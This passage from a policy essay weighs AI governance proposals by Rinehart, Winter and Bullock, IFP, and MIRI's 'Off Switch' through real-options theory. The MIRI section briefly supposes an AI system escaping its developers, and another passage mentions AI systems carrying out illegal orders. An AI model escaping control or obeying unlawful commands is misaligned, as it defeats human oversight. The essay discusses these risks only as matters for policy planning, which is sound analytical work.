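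Putting off the research for one year would hurt a government if the danger came in the single year when an earlier start would have had the meters ready. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid future, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050, an average rise of 0.2 percentage points a year. If metering could prevent one such catastrophe in ten, a year's delay would add 0.02 percentage points to the risk. With the $500 billion loss from the break-even example, the expected loss from the delay is $100 million, and it would be far larger for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. A year of research on metering would probably cost less than $100 million, so it looks worth starting now if the rapid future is at all likely. Producing the meters can wait until the designers have a version that rival countries have tried and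 failed to defeat.

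## Policy papers that use the argument, and where they overreach

A government can pay for research on chip meters and still decide never to produce any. Policy writers have used the same reasoning to support much larger conclusions. One uses real options theory to argue against passing AI laws, while others use it to argue for building the means to stop AI development worldwide. They also disagree about how long it takes a government to get ready and what it should do once it is ready.

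### Does the ability to act later come free?

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) responds to people who worry that technology is outrunning the law. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks legislators are often wrong to hurry. Much like a firm with a real option, a regulator can issue a rule now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more. Issuing the rule gives up that flexibility, so the rule has to be good enough to make up for the loss.

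In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) start from nearly the same premises and recommend a large program of government spending. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, which Christoph Winter directs. They assume that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will force governments to oversee it to some degree, and that the institutions for this oversight will take years to build.

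| Step in the argument | Rinehart | Winter and Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| What people know now | Too little to see where the problems will be | Too little to choose good rules |
| Rules written early | Will probably be wrong | Will probably be wrong, and hard to change |
| Ability to act later | Regulators already have it | Takes years to build |
| Conclusion | Do not rush to pass AI bills | Build capacity now and leave restrictive rules for later |

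They agree that rigid rules can quickly become outdated, and Winter and Bullock have the better examples. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to cover such models.

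The disagreement is in the third row. Rinehart lists more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection law, product recalls and many court cases. These are real powers, and the White House showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model within days without a new statute. But most of these powers are suited to harm that has already happened to someone who can complain. A product recall, for example, does nothing about a model whose weights are already public.

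In the break-even formula, Rinehart's assumption amounts to setting *s*, the share of the loss that a late start fails to prevent, close to zero. That seems reasonable for biased hiring software or a misleading chatbot. Where the assumption is wrong, the theory implies the opposite policy, because a regulator that could not act in time does not hold an option.

Rinehart also remarks that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". This is a large concession, because detection requires people to do it. Most of what Winter and Bullock want first would help with detection: confidential reports from developers, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and pay and hiring rules that would let agencies recruit people who understand the results. The post mainly argues against hasty bills, especially in the states, and someone could accept all of it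 and still vote to fund a team of testers.

Rinehart points out, as advocates of capacity mostly do not, that a regulator's option creates uncertainty for companies, because they do not know what the rules will be. This helps to explain why some large firms ask for regulation. A standing power to halt training would have the same effect, since investors would have to allow for its use even if nobody ever used it. Winter and Bullock say that their own measures would have a negligible effect on innovation, which is plausible for reporting but would not be for a power to halt.

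Legislators can also lock in a decision to wait. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, for ten years in one version and five in the final one. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the moratorium or to pass much in its place. People who want to wait for more information should object to a law that would stop states from acting on it.

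### Preparing only where it pays anyway

IFP's August 2026 report relies on weaker premises than Winter and Bullock do. The evidence that automated research will bring serious dangers is real but limited. If the dangers do appear, voters will demand action, and an unprepared government will do something crude. Some preparations cost little or would pay off in any case. IFP concludes that the government should make those preparations now, and it sets five tests for choosing them. A measure should:

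- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never arrive;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

IFP also uses "pacing" in a conditional sense. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research become too dangerous, and at what thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it reasons to move its researchers and computing power to other work, such as serving customers or making AI safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants CAISI to draft guidelines but does not ask anyone to commit to particular thresholds. It thinks most of the guidelines' value would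 come from having planned for the aftermath of a sudden jump in capabilities.

The argument is hard to fault, partly because it relies very little on option value. A measure that passes the third test is worth taking whether or not the danger comes, and the fifth test excludes measures that would do great harm if misused. But the tests are so cautious that they cannot justify anything a government would need only in an emergency.

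Some of IFP's 23 recommendations are also in tension with the rest. IFP wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and faster construction of American data centers, to give the United States a longer lead over China, and with it more time and leverage. But more data centers could bring forward the capabilities that the other measures are meant to prepare for. China may also be less willing to work on joint verification, which IFP recommends too, while the United States is tightening controls against it. IFP can reply that a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down, but a government could equally use that lead to go faster.

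### MIRI's Off Switch

Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI. They ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt" by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. In their plan, officials would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped its developers. A pause of months to years would follow, and then a moratorium that might last decades.

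Barnett and Scher offer two separate arguments for standby capacity. The first, meant for everybody, is that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to, whatever anyone now thinks of the risks, and that the same tools would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is an option argument, and its conclusion is close to Winter and Bullock's.

The other argument states their own view that, on the present course, AI will probably cause a catastrophe, which could include human extinction. They think only a global halt would reduce the risk enough. Governments are not yet willing to impose one, and the capacity to do so would take a long time to build, so they should start building it now. MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, is blunter still. It calls a global halt "the only sufficient response" and recommends starting with the Off Switch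 if a halt is not politically feasible yet.

Quasi-option value comes from news that might change a decision, so someone who would halt AI whatever the news gets none of it. In the land example, this person resembles a planner who has already decided to preserve the forest and is waiting for a court's permission. MIRI is waiting for political will, and is open about it. That can be a good reason to build standby capacity, but the case then depends on whether a halt is needed, which an appeal to flexibility cannot settle.

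The same machinery would still be an option for an undecided government. Barnett and Scher leave some room for this by suggesting that an Off Switch could have several levels, covering different activities for different lengths of time. They list as open questions when to use each level and how many false alarms to accept. A doubtful official could reasonably ask the Off Switch's advocates what evidence would persuade them not to use it. Barnett and Scher say that a halt would end once there was justified confidence that development could resume without catastrophic risk, but that doesn't explain what would make a halt unnecessary in the first place.

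An Off Switch would also have effects well before anyone used it, because officials can't stop every dangerous project unless they know where the chips are and what people are doing with them. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI may need more monitoring than other technologies that countries have agreed to ban, because the same equipment has so many harmless uses.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised this problem in an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Ball takes the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously and favors small, robust steps, but thinks that ensuring the government could stop any malicious developer of an open model would bring "massive government intrusion into private life". Tracking the chips in a few hundred large data centers is a mild intrusion. But if better algorithms let small groups train dangerous models on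 modest hardware, keeping the Off Switch working would mean monitoring far more people, whether or not any danger had appeared.

### Is there any limit to what readiness is worth?

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should put "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" into keeping their options open. They say that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being a waste of money, a 5 percent chance that it helps with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. They limit this to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm.

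The calculation leaves out how much the measure would help. Suppose the stakes are worth $100 trillion and a measure has a 5 percent chance of working. If success would cut the risk of losing everything by one in a thousand, the measure is worth $5 billion, and it could cost no more than $5 million if it had to repay its cost a thousand times over. If success would cut the risk by only one in a million, the measure is worth $5 million, far less than the $84 million a year that IFP proposes for CAISI. Winter and Bullock's phrase "some positive impact" covers both cases.

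It also leaves out the chance of doing harm. Suppose the better of these two measures has a 1 percent chance of backfiring, perhaps because officials abuse it, and that backfiring would raise the risk by one in two hundred. The expected harm is $5 billion, which cancels the whole benefit. Raising the stakes tenfold does not help, because it multiplies both the benefit and the harm by ten. A government that accepts the argument should therefore worry less about a measure's price, which looks trivial at such stakes, and much more about whether the measure might do damage.

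Winter and Bullock raise this problem against an argument for strict precaution. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so there may be infinite stakes on both sides. The same objection applies to their own 5 percent. Without some estimate of harm, advocates of banning AI research and advocates of racing ahead could both use the calculation unchanged.

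Their best defense is that the measures on their list cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. That is true of many of the measures. They say, for example, that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. But "effort" and "political capital" are limited, even if money isn't. A Congress that passes 27 laws in a year cannot pass every bill that has a 5 percent chance of helping. If every measure passes a test, the test can't help Congress decide which to take first.

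In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal" technology, recommend putting the same effort into resilience instead, which means making society better at withstanding attacks wherever they come from. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, and security experts could be paid to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They think restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities gains a few months at most, because rivals catch up. A new inspector and a new DNA-screening program would both easily pass Winter and Bullock's test, so a government would still have to compare them.

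The theory of options also does not support unlimited spending. An option is worth no more than the loss it could prevent multiplied by the chance of using it well. In the earlier example, with a 10 percent chance of a $500 billion loss, the capacity was worth $30 billion with perfect news and $6 billion with a good but fallible warning system. Bigger stakes raise these limits but do not remove them. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, similarly finds that for companies adopting AI, a pilot project beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so great uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot.

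A more modest claim would still hold. The testers, reports and whistleblower protections on Winter and Bullock's list cost little compared with the value of even a small reduction in a very large risk, so their price is a poor reason to reject them. Money may not be the main obstacle anyway. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that higher pay alone will not solve the government's hiring problem.

### Who would hold the hammer?

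Winter and Bullock address the objection that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) states the worry more precisely, asking whether a proposed fix reaches the place where a risk arises or "simply hands policymakers a very large hammer". In a shorter version of Winter and Bullock's essay, published in July, Bullock (2026) admits being unable to promise that nobody will abuse new powers or that everyone will agree on when to use them.

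Their first reply is that the measures they recommend are poor tools for abuse. The government's shutdown of Anthropic's models in June gives this some support, because the government apparently took little input from the testers it already had. Adding experts would not obviously have made the shutdown worse, and might have made it better if the government had listened to them.

They also rely on elected officials to keep agencies in check, which in the United States means oversight by Congress and the White House. White House oversight is a weak safeguard because their own example of abuse comes from the executive branch. They write that in a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for a lawful position. A reader who commented on Bullock's article added that the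 Supreme Court ruled on June 29 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission has done much of the government's policing of technology companies. If the White House is the most likely source of misuse, the protection has to come from Congress and the courts.

*Democratic legitimacy.* Agencies can write rules faster if they skip public comment and can update definitions faster than Congress, but both shortcuts take decisions away from the people's representatives. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off. They answer that being unprepared is worse for democracy, since a government surprised by very powerful AI might seize control of the whole field in a secret crash program, as the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted. Preparation would give the public other choices and time to make them.

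Concentrated power is the objection they take most seriously. It is why they leave out any large expansion of emergency authorities such as the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry. They observe that the moves made or threatened against Anthropic, such as excluding it from defense supply chains or forcing it to change a model, are ones a government might need to make quickly in a real emergency. They see no full solution, but one partial remedy they like is to forbid officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

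Leaving out emergency powers is the best protection in the essay, but it leaves Winter and Bullock's plan with most of what a government needs to recognize a danger and little of what it needs to stop one. The earlier example of building only the slow parts favored such a plan over a wide range of probabilities, provided the legislature could pass the missing law within months. Winter and Bullock's own remarks about Congress make that doubtful. The conditional rules they suggest regulators adopt, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, may offer a middle course. Such a rule would save time in a crisis, but regulators would first need the legal authority to write it, and an official who could decide that the trigger had occurred would hold much of the power that Winter and Bullock wanted to leave out.

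Barnett and Scher answer the same objection by spreading control among countries. They concede that an Off Switch could serve authoritarian ends, and they rate its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium, the same as for leaving AI companies largely alone. They argue that a treaty with equal duties for every member would be safer than a halt imposed by whichever country won the race. But they don't choose who would hold the switch. They name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries as possibilities, and the risks of these differ a great deal. For example, a Security Council veto would make it harder for one country to abuse the switch, but it would also let one country block a necessary halt.

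Kapoor and Narayanan think control over AI would tend to grow, whoever held it. The techniques for building AI are widely known, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and eventually perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates to say in advance where they would stop. They object to restriction but support some of what Winter and Bullock want, including transparency rules and audits. Their question is still a fair one for anyone who wants a standing power to halt, because that power would be useless unless it kept up with the technology.

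### Would it be a real option?

Business scholars had a similar argument about companies in the early 2000s, when managers were starting to call all sorts of speculative projects "real options". Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, objected that a series of investments is not an option merely because one leads to the next. Tewari condenses their warning into three conditions. The holder must have a credible right to act later, the possible loss must be bounded, and there must still be a meaningful decision to make. Adner and Levinthal do not present their case as a list of conditions, but Tewari's version is a convenient test for the four proposals.

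| Proposal | Credible right to act later | Bounded downside | Real decision still to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | Existing powers, which may be too blunt or too slow | Costs nothing now, but the loss from acting late has no limit | Yes |
| Winter and Bullock | Good information, but no new power to halt | Mostly, because they leave out emergency powers | Yes, with the trigger left open |
| IFP | Legal threats at home, and verification tools that do not exist yet | Yes, by design | Yes, with thresholds for CAISI to draft |
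| Barnett and Scher | Yes, if countries agree to build it | Doubtful, since monitoring begins before any halt | For an undecided government, but hardly for MIRI |

No proposal clearly meets all three conditions. Only one creates a strong power to act, and it has the largest downside. This is to be expected from the break-even formula, because the features that make a restriction quick and effective also make it easy to misuse.

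Adner and Levinthal focused mainly on abandonment. An option limits losses only if its holder can abandon it, and they described several traps that prevent this. Nobody can prove that a project has failed for good, since more time or money might always rescue it. Most projects have no expiry date. And the executives who hold the option are different people from the managers whose careers depend on it. Employees at one high-technology firm they talked to used the name "death row" for projects that the company had agreed to end but repeatedly spared.

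Each trap has a counterpart in standby capacity. If AI turns out to be safe, a government should scale the capacity back, but no test can show that AI will never become dangerous, so an agency could always ask for one more year. Legislators would hear the case for keeping the capacity mostly from staff whose jobs depend on it. Governments do sometimes give up powers over technology. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, but people outside the agencies had to fight for the change.

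Another difficulty is that an agency that tests AI produces much of the evidence on which its own powers and budget depend. The owner of a stock option, by contrast, can't change the share price, which everyone can see. Even honest staff might look harder for danger than for reassurance, or a president who wanted no bad news might press them to do the opposite. Either way, the evidence for activating the standby capacity is less independent than in the textbook case. It would help to use outside testers alongside the government's own and to publish results in a form that others can check.

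Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the criteria for stopping before the project starts. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a reply in the same journal issue, thought this far too strict. They argued that people learn as they go, so their criteria ought to change, and that a project can be valuable because its owner can expand, shrink or redirect it, as well as end it. For instance, a government could move AI inspectors to routine testing of medical or financial software. McGrath and her coauthors would count as an option almost any resource that opens up future choices and improves its owner's access to them. That is reasonable for a company, but nearly all public spending on AI would qualify by this standard, so the label would no longer help a legislature much in deciding which spending to approve.

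AI policy needs both fixed rules and discretion. Fixed technical criteria go out of date quickly, as SB 1047's cost threshold would have, so Winter and Bullock want agencies to be able to revise their definitions. But an agency that can freely revise the definition of danger can also put off abandonment forever, or activate a restriction for reasons nobody foresaw.

Congress could separate the two by letting experts update the tests while the statute fixes who may activate a restriction, how long it lasts without a vote, and when the powers themselves expire. An expiry date would force somebody to defend keeping the capacity. But the powers might lapse shortly before they were needed if Congress could not agree on renewing them.
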